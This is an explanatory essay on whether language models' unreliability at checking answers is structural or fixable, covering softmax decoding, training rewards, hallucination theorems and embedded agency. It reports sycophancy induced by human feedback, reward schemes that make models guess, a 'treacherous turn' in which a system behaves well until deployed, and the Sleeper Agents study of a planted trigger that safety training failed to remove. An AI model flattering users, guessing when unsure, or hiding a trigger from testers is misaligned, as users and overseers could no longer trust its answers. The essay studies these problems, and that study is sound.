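# Is the unreliability of language model verification structural or an engineering problem?

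## The disputed claim and the terms needed to judge it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make errors and are unreliable at identifying which of their answers are wrong. Some writers hold that these failures are structural, because the models approximate the world without a formal framework for belief and decision. Others hold that better training, testing and system design can reduce the errors as far as any use requires.

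A fault is structural if it comes from the kind of system being used, so that no improvement to a system of that kind can remove it. It is an engineering problem if better training, data, tests and design can reduce the error rate to whatever level a use requires. If a tax office's model has an engineering problem, the office can wait for a better model or pay for more tests. If the fault is structural, the office has to keep the model away from decisions where a mistake would do serious harm, or use something other than the model to catch its mistakes.

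### From a prompt to a text

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for non-specialists, puts the usual vocabulary size at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. The model then computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a higher score means a better fit as the next token. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so the probabilities are positive and add up to one.

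*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example in which a customer has written in about a refund. The vocabulary has only four tokens, and each would start a different action by a customer-service system.

| Candidate next token | Raw score | *e* to that power | Probability | Probability at temperature 0.5 | Probability at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 12.182 | 0.637 | 0.869 | 0.453 |
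| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 3.857 | 0.202 | 0.087 | 0.255 |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 2.718 | 0.142 | 0.043 | 0.214 |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.368 | 0.019 | 0.001 | 0.079 |

A routine called the decoder now picks one token. A greedy decoder always takes the most probable one, so the system looks up the order every time. A sampling decoder draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same message leads to a denial in about one run in fifty. Temperature is a setting that divides the scores before softmax. Low values concentrate the probability on the most probable token and high values spread it out, so at temperature 2 the denial occurs in about one run in thirteen. The program appends the chosen token to the text, computes new scores, and repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end. An early mistake therefore stays in the text and can affect every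 later token.

Random sampling does not fully explain a language model's errors, because sampling is optional. Hydari and Iqbal point out that the same model, input and numerical conditions produce the same scores each time, and that greedy decoding involves no randomness. If the top-scoring continuation is false, a model using greedy decoding will repeat the falsehood on every run.

The figure 0.637 is the chance that a certain token comes next, not the chance that a statement is true. If a true answer can be phrased in five ways, its probability may be spread over all five. Researchers use token probabilities as a rough measure of confidence, as Barolo notes, but they have to measure how well those probabilities track correctness.

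### What training adds

The scores depend on the model's parameters, which are millions or billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the model predicts each token in a huge body of text from the tokens before it, and a computer adjusts the parameters to make the actual token more probable. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the text carries no labels for true and false. Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text and does not follow instructions. Developers then train it on examples of instructions with good responses. For InstructGPT, an early model of this type, Barolo reports roughly 13,000 such examples written by people.

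Reinforcement learning comes next. The model produces an answer, a procedure scores it, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several responses to the same prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings and supplies the score. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) defines reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as the same set-up with the reward model replaced by a verification function, such as one that returns 1 if the final answer matches a reference answer and 0 if it does not. This suits mathematics and programming, where a program can make the comparison.

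Reinforcement learning doesn't change the loop of scoring, picking and appending, but it does change the probabilities, sometimes in ways that affect checking. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, describes how human feedback induces sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. A sycophantic model is poorly suited to telling people whether their own work is right.

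Scoring answers only as right or wrong also encourages guessing. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else, including "I don't know", earns 0, a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, so training will favour the guess. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) treats this as a key limitation of verifiable rewards and describes an alternative in which the model gives an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1, and the reward depends on both. Another remedy is to give the model some reward for "I don't know". In the experiments of *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a moderate reward for this reduced wrong answers significantly without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

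A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement made by a model. When OpenAI researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the birthday of one of them, Adam Tauman Kalai, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Theorems about hallucination use narrower definitions, which differ from one another. Abstention is declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". OpenAI published figures for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The model o4-mini abstained on 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. Its error rate was 49 points lower than o4-mini's, and its accuracy was two points lower. More than half of the answers it gave were still wrong, so its abstentions only partly separated good answers from bad.

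### Two meanings of "verification"

Writers on language models use "verification" to mean either checking or a guarantee. Checking is judging whether a given answer is right, and it can be done by a model, a program or a person. A guarantee is a stated limit on error that provably holds under stated conditions. A claim that language models "cannot verify" may refer to either.

Suppose a firm uses a model to check tax calculations. This is a realistic use: *LLM verification* (Cunningham, 2025) lists a tax return among the documents that models could check rule by rule. The model checks each return for errors such as a duplicated deduction or a rate from the wrong year, and over twelve months it catches 98 of every 100 faulty returns. That is good checking, but it is not a guarantee, because the figure describes past performance and nobody has shown what the model will do with a kind of return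 it has not processed before.

Now suppose that the model cannot check returns at all and marks every one "correct". An accountant draws 300 of the approved returns at random, reworks them by hand and finds no mistakes. If more than 1% of the approved returns were wrong, a sample of 300 would contain no mistakes less than 5% of the time. So the firm can state, with 95% confidence, that at most 1% of the approved returns are wrong. This guarantee comes entirely from the accountant's sample, and it no longer holds once the returns come from a different pool, for instance after a change in the tax law.

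*LLM's Verification Problem* (2026), a short essay, separates tasks where checking an answer takes much less work than producing it from tasks where checking takes nearly as much. Anyone can check a sum with a calculator or a web address by clicking on it. But to confirm a number that a model took from one table in a million PDF files, someone has to find the table again. A tax return involves both kinds of task. The additions are easy to check, but checking the claimed expenses means going through a box of receipts.

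When an answer is hard to check, developers often use a second model to check the first. The essay calls this circular because, if checking is about as hard as solving, it is unclear how much credibility the second model adds. Cunningham is more hopeful and suggests that models may be better at judging work than producing it. Neither piece offers measurements. The circularity would do less harm if the two models tended to fail on different cases, which experiments would need to test.

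### A formal decision framework in one small case

A formal decision framework consists of an explicit set of hypotheses, a rule for updating belief in them, and a rule for choosing by expected value. The tax firm can serve as an example, with invented numbers and a model that is fairly good at checking.

There are two hypotheses about a return, that it is right and that it is wrong. From its records the firm puts the probability of "right" at 0.8. It also knows that the model approves 90% of right returns and 30% of wrong ones. Approving a wrong answer is a false acceptance. The model approves this return, and the firm updates by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by how strongly that hypothesis predicted the evidence, and then rescales:

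- right: 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72
- wrong: 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06
- probability that the return is right, after the approval: 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.06) ≈ 0.92

The firm can file the return immediately and pay a $1,000 penalty if the return is wrong, or it can first pay an accountant $100 to find and fix any mistake. Before the approval, filing immediately had an expected cost of 0.2 × $1,000 = $200, so the accountant was worth the fee. After the approval, the expected cost is about 0.077 × $1,000 = $77, so the firm files without hiring the accountant.

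Every input to that decision is explicit, so a critic can dispute any of them. If the model actually approves 80% of wrong returns, the probability that this one is right falls to about 0.82, the expected cost of filing rises to about $182, and the firm should pay the accountant. The framework does not supply the approval rate, whether 30% or 80%, so someone has to measure it.

A language model asked "Should we file?" may give the same advice and even write out the same sums. But the advice comes from the token loop, and nobody has built a list of hypotheses, an update rule or a table of costs into that loop. Part of the dispute is whether training produces something in the parameters that performs the same functions.

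### No errors, a known limit, or a low rate

People who ask for a reliable model may want any of three things. They may want no errors on any input. They may want a guarantee, in the sense above, that errors stay within a known limit, such as "at most one answer in a hundred is wrong, for questions drawn from this source". Or they may accept a low error rate that they observe in use but cannot prove. People arguing about language models often shift from one of these aims to another.

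A model that answers "I don't know" to every question never states a falsehood, but it is useless. OpenAI denies that hallucinations are inevitable, on the grounds that a model can abstain. This argument is sound, but it doesn't establish how many useful answers a model must withhold to avoid giving false ones.

A known limit on the error rate can be high, such as a proof that at most 40% of answers are wrong, and a model can have a low error rate without any known limit. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* reports a test of 57 models on 200 invented species names, with a prompt that allowed the reply "NA" for an unknown species. The hallucination rate ranged from 0.5% for gpt-5-nano to 92% for llama-3.2-3b-instruct, an open model with about 3 billion parameters. This shows that the rate can vary widely among language models. It does not establish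 a limit on how often gpt-5-nano will be wrong about real but obscure species, which the test did not cover.

The difference between no errors and few errors is clearest in the mathematics. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts that no method entirely removes hallucinations on an infinite set of inputs, but proves that their probability can become negligible, given enough good data and a suitable algorithm. For example, a model that fails on every question longer than a million words and on no others gives infinitely many wrong answers, but its users will hardly ever see one. So a proof that errors cannot be eliminated does not rule out a known limit on errors or a low error rate. However, the paper proves only that a suitable combination of data and algorithm exists, not that anyone could realistically prepare it.

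### The positions

The missing-framework view, set out in a recent forum essay, is that language models are unreliable because they have no formal decision framework, and that repairs made after training cannot supply one. A second view is that limits bind every learner, because computability theory shows that any computable model must err on some inputs, whether or not it has such a framework. The engineering view is that the errors come from how developers train and score the models. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) therefore propose changing the scoring so that it stops rewarding guesses. A further proposal is to let the model stay fallible and get the guarantee from an outside checker, such as a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows by fixed rules.

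## The view that the missing decision framework is the cause

The missing-framework view starts from the contrast between the tax firm's explicit calculation and a language model's advice. As a recent forum essay sets it out, the argument runs as follows:

1. A language model has no explicit hypotheses about the world, no rule for updating belief in them and no rule for choosing by expected value.
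2. It still faces problems that trouble even agents with such rules. It has to judge what would follow from actions that nobody takes, reason about itself, and rely on a picture of the world that leaves most of the world out.
3. Without the rules, it has no formal means of detecting that it has handled one of these problems badly, or of limiting the damage.
4. Step-by-step reasoning, better training rewards and estimates of confidence can reduce errors, but they leave the model without the rules.
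5. Its poor checking is therefore a natural result of its design, and empirical work cannot fix it.

The essay's author is less certain than the last step suggests. They describe themselves as a newcomer to the field and invite correction. They are unconvinced that anyone can give strong assurances about a system that wasn't designed for formal verification, which is weaker than claiming that nobody can. They also want empirical safety research to continue and concede that provably safe systems may never match the most capable ones.

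### Agents smaller than their world

The problems in the argument come from *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the theory of AI safety. The paper describes two imaginary agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold in his head every game he might be playing. Emmy is an embedded agent, which means she lives inside the world she is trying to change. Embedded agents have no well-defined input and output channels, are smaller than their environment, can reason about and improve themselves, and are made of the same kind of parts as their environment.

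AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, resembles Alexei. It considers every computer program that could be producing its observations. A program of ℓ bits starts with a weight of 2^−ℓ, so a 10-bit program gets 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one. AIXI discards the programs that contradict its observations and takes the action with the highest expected reward according to the remaining programs. This is a complete formal decision framework, but no computer can run it. Emmy cannot imitate it because she is too small to store one exact model of her world, let alone every possible one.

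Emmy therefore lacks realizability, the condition that the true process behind the data is among the hypotheses a learner considers. The failure of this condition is called misspecification, and it can keep a learner from ever settling on a hypothesis. For example, a coin may be fair while the learner considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 70% of the time and that it lands heads 30% of the time. If the learner starts with even odds, each head multiplies the odds of the 70% hypothesis by 7/3 and each tail divides them by 7/3. The learner is more than 99% sure of the 70% hypothesis when heads lead by six, and just as sure of the 30% hypothesis when tails lead by six. A fair coin keeps moving between such leads, so the learner never settles. Demski and Garrabrant list this endless oscillation among the possible effects of misspecification, along with poorly calibrated probabilities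 and mistakes about causes. Even so, the learner's predictions are never much worse in total than those of its best hypothesis.

Even a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill raises the problem of counterfactuals, which is how to determine what would follow from an action one does not take. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that has access to its own code and receives whichever bill it takes. It searches for proofs about what each choice would pay. If it finds a proof that the $5 pays more, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10.

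The program would take the $5 if it found a proof of the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". The first half of the statement would then be true, and so would the second, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is true. So a proof of the statement would make the statement true. By Löb's theorem, a logical system that can prove this much about a statement can also prove the statement. Given enough time, the program finds the proof and takes the $5.

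Self-reference causes trouble for world models too. If a mapmaker has to draw the route of an unfinished road, and the builders will read the map and then deliberately choose a different route, no map can be accurate, however much the mapmaker knows.

### From Emmy to a chatbot

The essay's author accepts that language models are not the survey's idealised agents. Within one conversation, a model looks more like Alexei, because it receives and produces text while its parameters stay fixed. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) similarly describes agents built on language models as a learned core that exchanges symbols with an engineered program. A model looks more like Emmy over a longer period. Its answers influence its users, and developers train later models partly on those conversations, so the model is part of the world it describes.

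Demski and Garrabrant treat their puzzles as signs that theorists have the wrong basic concepts of agency, and they worry about developers building powerful systems with those concepts. They do not predict that real systems will fail at the puzzles, and they write that in most cases they are not trying to connect a puzzle directly to a specific failure. The essay's author has to make that connection for chatbots.

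The choice between the two bills shows how hard this is. The program takes the $5 because it reasons by formal proof about its own code. A language model choosing between the bills does not search for such proofs, and may avoid this failure for that reason. People also take the $10 easily, and Demski and Garrabrant admit that nobody yet understands how they do it. They point out that evolution produced human brains by brute-force search, without understanding any of these problems.

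### From "no guarantee" to "unreliable"

The first step is correct, but it leaves open whether training produces an equivalent framework in the model's parameters. It also applies only to the model itself. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* describes agents in which the surrounding program handles part of the control, and a developer could put an explicit table of hypotheses and losses in that program.

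The claim that the model works from an incomplete picture of the world is an inference, and it is hard to reconcile with the first step, because a system with no hypotheses cannot have a set of hypotheses that leaves out the truth. The claim makes sense if each possible setting of the parameters counts as a hypothesis about which text comes next. Almost certainly no setting exactly matches the way people write, but that doesn't determine how large the errors are. A weather model leaves out nearly everything about the atmosphere, and its forecasts for tomorrow are still useful.

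The argument's least supported step is from "no formal means of detecting errors" to "poor at detecting errors". The tax firm's model had no formal means of detecting errors, yet it caught 98 of every 100 faulty returns. The firm's accountant is in much the same position. She doesn't write out her hypotheses, she is smaller than the world, and she has to judge her own reliability with the same mind that makes the mistakes. If these facts showed that a language model must check badly, they would show the same of her. A defender could reply that the firm has long experience of accountants and knows what kinds of mistakes they make. That is a good reason to trust her more, but it rests on a track record, which a language model could also acquire.

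A guarantee does not require a decision framework either. The accountant's random sample produced a guarantee for a model that approved every return. The essay's author accepts that conformal prediction, a statistical method, can guarantee how often a set of candidate answers contains the right one if new cases are interchangeable with old ones. They object that the guarantee does not extend to new kinds of case, and add that Agnimo and colleagues (2026) found a highly variable and often weak link between estimates of uncertainty and hallucination. This is a serious objection to current methods, but it does not show that the missing framework is to blame. An embedded agent with a Bayesian framework would also lose its usual guarantees.

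The argument better explains why errors are hard to trace. If the tax firm's calculation leads to a bad decision, someone can look for the wrong number, but when a language model gives bad advice, there may be no single assumption to correct. Developers therefore often have to find the model's faults one failure at a time.

### Finite tests and endless inputs

The essay's other argument is that tests cannot show what they have missed, because developers can try only a finite number of the endless possible prompts.

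Demski and Garrabrant give a precise version of the problem. Suppose a program should print only 1s, a single 0 would be a catastrophe, and the testers cannot understand the code. To be certain that an unknown program of a given length is safe, they would have to watch it print 1s for at least as long as the slowest unsafe program of that length takes to print a 0. As programs get longer, this time grows faster than any function a computer can calculate, so no practical amount of testing is enough in general. Restricting the test to short programs helps in theory, but the difficulty still rises extremely quickly with length.

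This means observation alone can't give certainty, but it can still establish a limit on the error rate. The accountant's finite sample of 300 returns supported a limit of 1% for any number of further returns from the same pool. A sample that size is much less likely to reveal rare faults. If a model fails on one return in 10,000, a random sample of 300 will contain no failures about 97% of the time. A failure that rare can still be serious, for example if it involves a fraudulent return worth millions.

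The danger is greater if a system behaves differently during testing. Demski and Garrabrant describe a "treacherous turn", in which a system performs well until it has left training and then fails where it can do the most damage. The essay's author cites *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which planted a hidden trigger in a model and found that safety training did not remove it and sometimes taught the model to conceal it better. The experiment shows that training can miss a hidden fault, but it does not measure how often such faults arise without being planted.

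Demski and Garrabrant say their example would be easy if the testers could examine the code, so the obstacle is that nobody can read the program, not that it lacks a decision framework. An explicit framework would help to the extent that it made the program readable.

### Inherent for a different reason

Peter Denning also concludes that the fault is inherent, but for reasons unrelated to decision theory. In *In Large Language Models We Trust?* (2025), an opinion piece in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, he notes that chip makers measure how the error rate rises with clock speed and warn customers not to run the chip too fast. He writes that researchers have found no comparable "safe operating range" for language models, and that the models have no means of verifying that their statements are true.

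Denning starts with a theorem about neural networks, the programs at the core of language models. He says that, with enough data and capacity, a network can approximate any continuous and bounded function as closely as required. "Continuous" means that a small change in the input produces a small change in the output. Language often breaks this condition, since adding "not" to a tax rule can reverse the right answer. Denning concludes that the network's error on text has no limit, and that the token loop can make matters worse by feeding each mistake back in as input.

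Denning concludes more from the theorem than it supports. In its standard form, it shows that an accurate network exists, not that training will find it. Where the theorem does not apply, there is no guarantee, but the error rate can still be low. His account also conflicts with the missing-framework view. He is willing to trust neural networks for scientific tasks such as short-range weather prediction, and those networks have no decision framework either. If he is right about them, a system can be reliable without one.

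Denning reports that early experiments sometimes brought the hallucination rate down to about 15%, which he considers too high for critical applications. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, tested 11 models on seven medical tasks. Prompting Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 87.6% to more than 97%. MedGemma models, which Google trained specially on medical text, scored between 28.6% and 61.9%. These tests differ from those Denning had in mind, so the rates are not directly comparable, but rates below 15% are clearly possible on some tasks.

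Step-by-step reasoning significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the comparisons that Kim and colleagues made. This is a problem for Denning's view, because such reasoning makes a model feed more of its own output back in before it answers. If that loop mainly amplified mistakes, more of it should have made the answers worse. Kim and colleagues take the improvement as evidence that the models check their own work, but the models may instead have produced better answers in the first place. Physicians who audited the remaining hallucinations traced 64–72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or time rather than to gaps in knowledge. That fits the essay's claim that reasoning is the weak point, but changing the prompt reduced hallucinations without adding a decision framework.

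## The view that no computable model can avoid error

Some researchers think errors are structural because of computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what programs can and cannot do. A system is computable if an ordinary computer with unlimited time and memory could produce its outputs. Every language model is computable, and so is the tax firm's calculation with Bayes' rule. If computability makes errors unavoidable, a model with a formal decision framework will make them too.

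### A truth that contradicts every model

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) uses a diagonal argument, a method Georg Cantor devised to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. The table below applies this argument to three models and three questions whose answers are numbers.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **4** | 10 | 1 |
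| Model B | 4 | **9** | 3 |
| Model C | 5 | 7 | **2** |
| A truth that makes every model wrong at least once | 5 | 10 | 3 |
| A truth that makes every model wrong from some question onwards | 5 | 11 | 4 |

The fourth row adds one to each bold answer on the diagonal. Model A is then wrong about question 1, model B about question 2 and model C about question 3, although each model gets one question right. The method also works for an endless list of models, because the list of possible questions is endless. Further training doesn't help, because Xu and colleagues give every stage of a model's training its own row.

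In the last row, the correct answer to question 1 is one more than model A's answer, the correct answer to question 2 is one more than the higher of A's and B's answers, and the correct answer to question 3 is one more than the highest of all three models' answers. Model A is therefore wrong on every question, model B from the second question onwards, and model C from the third. If the table goes on forever, every model gets infinitely many questions wrong.

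The paper states the result for text, using these definitions:

- A function *f* assigns exactly one correct output, *f*(*s*), to every input *s*.
- A model *h* is a computable function that gives an output for every input, and *h*ᵢ is the model after training on *i* examples of inputs with their correct outputs.
- The model hallucinates with respect to *f* if, for every *i*, there is at least one input *s* for which *h*ᵢ(*s*) ≠ *f*(*s*).

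The theorem is that for every computable model *h* there is a computable *f* such that every *h*ᵢ is wrong on infinitely many inputs.

Even "I don't know" is a hallucination by this definition if *f*(*s*) is something else. But Xu and colleagues accept in their discussion that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They add that a model that answers any question outside its training data will hallucinate "in some formal world", meaning for some choice of *f*.

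That qualification greatly limits what the theorem shows about real errors. The proof starts with a model and then constructs a truth that the model gets wrong. For example, the theorem applies even to a program that adds whole numbers perfectly, because the program is wrong if the truth is defined as the sum plus one. Nobody would call the program unreliable for that reason. The theorem rules out a model that is right for every possible truth, but it doesn't rule out one that is always right about addition or tax law.

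Xu and colleagues also conclude that no model can prevent its own hallucinations, because any routine it uses to check itself is part of *h*. They say the same of a group of models, which they treat as one larger model. So adding a second language model to check the first cannot make the pair infallible, but it could still catch nearly every mistake that people care about.

### Hard questions that nobody designed to defeat a model

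The objection about invented truths does not apply to the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly in every case. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) uses his result to show that any model that always answers "stops" or "runs forever" makes infinitely many mistakes. If a model made only 50, a programmer could store the right answers to those 50 cases in a table and use the model for all the others. The table and the model together would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

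This proof requires the model to answer every time. Mohsin and colleagues object that a refusal "reveals incompleteness". It does, but a system can be incomplete without giving any false answers. They also point out that users ask whether a loop in their code will end. Some loops obviously do, such as one that adds up twelve monthly payments, and the theorem doesn't show that the programs people actually write are among those a model must get wrong.

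Mohsin and colleagues also restate the theorem about infinitely many errors, but their proof has a mistake. For question *k*, they choose which model to contradict by taking the remainder when *k* is divided by *k* + 1. That remainder is always *k*, so they contradict each model only once. An easy fix is to contradict model 1, then models 1 and 2, then models 1, 2 and 3, and so on.

Xu and colleagues describe problems that are solvable in principle but take too long. One is to write out every string of a given length using only the letters a and b. There are 2 strings of length 1, 4 of length 2 and over a million of length 20, so a model whose running time grows more slowly than the number of strings must eventually fail. They gave this task to two Llama models, GPT-3.5 and two versions of GPT-4, and told them not to answer with a script. The best model managed length 6, and none managed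 length 7.

The experiment is poor evidence for the theorem. There are only 128 strings of length 7, and a laptop can print them almost instantly. Xu and colleagues call it surprising that the models failed when the answer was so short. Exponential growth explains why every model must fail at some length, but not why these models failed at 7. That failure looks like an ordinary error that better training or a short script could fix.

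A limit on storage is more relevant to everyday mistakes. A model stored in 1,000 bits can be in at most 2^1,000 different states, but there are 2^2,000 possible sequences of 2,000 coin tosses, so most of those sequences cannot be recovered from any such model. Mohsin and colleagues apply this reasoning to specific dates, numerical constants and details about obscure people or things, which a model has to memorise because it cannot infer them from a pattern. Kalai's birthday is a fact of this kind. This limit applies to the facts a model can store, not to its ability to detect that it lacks one. It also differs from the statistical lower bound of Kalai and co-authors, which concerns the errors that pretraining produces.

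### Infinitely many errors with a negligible probability

The strongest reply to the diagonal argument starts from a stronger version of it. Xu and colleagues' theorem allows a different truth for each model, but *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* proves that a single truth can make every computable model wrong on infinitely many inputs. The proof applies the rule behind the table's last row to a list of every computable model. The resulting truth is not computable, because a program that computed it would be on the list yet never be wrong.

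The paper then turns from the number of errors to their probability. It allows each question to have several acceptable answers and defines the hallucination probability as the chance that a model gives an unacceptable answer to a question drawn at random from some source. It proves that a suitable training method can bring this probability as close to zero as desired, even for the truth that defeats every model, under three conditions:

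- The training questions are independent random draws from the same source as the questions the model will face in use.
- Every answer in the training data is acceptable.
- There are enough training examples.

Developers can't tell in advance how many examples are enough unless they know something about the lengths of the questions, for example that at most one in 200 has more than 20 characters. Even without this knowledge, the probability falls towards zero as the data grow.

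The training method in the proof, Rote Memorizer, stores every training question with its answer and returns a blank for any other question. With enough data, its table contains nearly all the short questions users are likely to ask. It fails on the rest, including infinitely many longer ones, but very long questions are rare. The authors use Rote Memorizer to show that the diagonal argument cannot force a high error rate, but they don't recommend training models this way.

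The paper's formula can require far more data than a training corpus contains. Suppose users write with 26 letters and a space, and just over 99.5% of their questions have at most 20 characters. To be 99% confident of a hallucination probability below 1%, the formula requires about 1.7 × 10^34 examples. Xu and colleagues put the usual size of a training corpus at trillions of tokens, and a trillion is 10^12.

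The paper also proves that no method can avoid this exponential growth if it assumes nothing about the truth. But real language is full of patterns, and a model that has learned how to add does not need to have seen every sum. The authors therefore warn against reading their figure as the amount of data that practical models need. They say a proof for realistic amounts would need assumptions about natural language, and that suitable ones are hard to find.

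The other conditions are not strictly met in practice either. Text from the internet is not a random sample of the questions users will ask. The paper also treats the truth as fixed, but some facts, such as tax rates, change. It requires every training answer to be acceptable, although the authors say the result essentially holds if the most frequent answer to each question is acceptable. Mohsin and colleagues mention error rates of 2–3% in training data. Errors at that rate might do little harm if they were scattered, but a popular misconception could still make the most frequent answer wrong.

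The result succeeds as a reply to the diagonal argument. The paper also concludes that if hallucinations cause problems in practice, the fault lies with the data or the algorithm. This supports the engineering view less than it seems to, because blaming the data would not help a developer if the necessary data could never exist. Experiments have to settle how much data real questions require.

### Accuracy, trust and ability

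If a model may say "I don't know", it can avoid false statements by abstaining often enough. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, a paper for the 2026 Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing (FORC), ask what such a model has to give up. They define three properties:

- A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim. It may abstain.
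- A group of people trusts a system if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate. They may base this on a proof, on tests or on nothing at all.
- A system reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

They prove that no system can have all three properties. In a simple version of the argument, the system is a program checker that always finishes and gives the same answer each time. Someone writes a new program that runs the checker on the program's own code to test whether it always stops. The program then runs forever if the checker's answer is yes, and stops immediately if the answer is anything else.

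An accurate checker can't reply that the program will stop, because the program would read that reply and run forever. The checker therefore replies "I don't know", and the program stops. Anyone who trusts the checker can prove this in a few lines. Without that trust, they could prove only that the program stops if the checker is accurate, and would have to run the program to find out whether it stops.

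Retraining the checker to recognise this program does not solve the problem, because someone can write another program that consults the retrained checker. The theorem applies to any checker that is a program, including one that reasons by formal logic. Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that people are better than machines in general, and they distance themselves from the argument by the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose that human mathematicians can do what no machine can. A person can solve the puzzle because the program consults the checker and not that person. If it consulted the firm's accountant and did the opposite of what she predicted, she could not predict it correctly either.

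The theorem still holds if the system only has to be calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities roughly match how often things happen. Panigrahy and Sharan let these probabilities be off by up to 0.25. Even then, for any calibrated system that always finishes, there is a program that stops with probability at least 0.99 but on which the system must always abstain. The result also does not depend on programs that might run forever. For any time limit, there is a program that a short proof shows will not stop within the limit, but an accurate checker needs almost all of that time to determine this.

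The theorem rules out a system that people can safely assume never errs and that also solves everything they can prove. It allows a trusted checker that is always right when it answers but sometimes abstains on a problem that a person could solve. It doesn't show how often the checker must abstain, and the only problems it proves to be out of reach are built around the checker itself. The figures in a tax return, by contrast, don't change in response to the output of the model checking them. Panigrahy and Sharan suggest that programs that call the system checking them may become plausible as AI systems become more general. Even then, such a program would put a problem out of the checker's reach only if it also did the opposite of what the checker predicted.

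### Whether retrieval or further learning escapes the limit

*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025; AAAI 2026 conference) accepts that a model on its own must hallucinate, but claims that two methods let it escape this limit. One is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds relevant passages in a collection of documents and adds them to the prompt. The other is continual learning, in which developers keep updating the model's parameters with new information.

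They treat retrieval as an oracle. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that instantly gives the right answer to any question of a certain kind, even a question that no program can answer. They prove that for some choice of truth, every ordinary model hallucinates but a model with an oracle never does. In the proof, they define the truth as whatever the oracle replies, and the model with the oracle repeats that reply word for word, so it can't be wrong.

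Real retrieval differs from this oracle because the documents may be wrong or may not contain the answer, the search may find the wrong passage, and the model may misread the right one. Mohsin and colleagues treat retrieval itself as fragile, because only a limited number of passages fit in the prompt and the search can rank them badly. A document collection also can't answer every halting question. Once its contents are fixed, the documents, the search program and the model form a single computable system, so the diagonal argument applies to that system.

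Xu and colleagues also say that their theorem does not cover models that use outside knowledge, but their reason is more modest. The theorem assumes that a model learns about the truth only from examples, and a database or calculator can supply information in other ways. For example, a model that passes every sum to a calculator can get them all right. Xu and colleagues describe outside knowledge as potentially effective and say that how well it works at scale is still an open question.

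Shi and colleagues' own experiment shows the difference between retrieval and an oracle. They made up scientific facts, such as that an element called Aurorium is a room-temperature superconductor, and asked Mistral-7B, a small open model, 1,000 questions about them.

| Method | Accuracy | Score with 15% noise in the data | Drop in accuracy on a general-knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval alone | about 98.6% | 76.5% | 0% |
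| Continual learning alone | about 81.0% | not applicable | 12.4% |
| Retrieval combined with continual learning | about 96.5% | 92.3% | 1.1% |

An oracle would have scored 100% by definition. Retrieval came close when the documents were clean, but its score fell by about 22 points when 15% of the data were noisy. The combined method was much less affected by noise. These results can help developers reduce errors on this task, but they do not show whether any system is exempt from a theorem about all possible inputs.

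Shi and colleagues make a narrower claim for continual learning, which they say escapes only the limit on storage, because each update brings in new information. An update can add a missing fact, but a network with a fixed number of parameters has a fixed storage capacity. In the experiment, continual learning alone made the model worse at general knowledge, though the test does not show whether limited capacity was the cause. Continual learning does not escape the diagonal argument, because Xu and colleagues' theorem covers every stage of training.

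Shi and colleagues also extend the diagonal argument to models that choose their answers at random. They show that every such model has a question on which its chance of being wrong is at least one divided by the number of possible outputs. If there are a million possible outputs, this minimum is only one in a million. The actual chance may be far higher, but the theorem does not show that it is.

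### What the theorems leave open

No computable system can answer every question correctly whatever the truth may be, and none can answer every halting question correctly. A program can still avoid all mistakes at a task with a known method, such as addition. A system can also avoid false statements by abstaining, but Panigrahy and Sharan show that if people trust such a system, it will sometimes abstain on problems that people can solve.

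The error rate can still have a known limit. The accountant's sample supports her limit even though the model that approved the returns is computable. But she needs a way to find the right answer for each return she checks, and the theorems do not provide one.

The theorems imply almost nothing about how low an observed error rate can be. The models in the test with invented species names are all computable, so the theorems apply to all of them and cannot explain why some did so much better than others.

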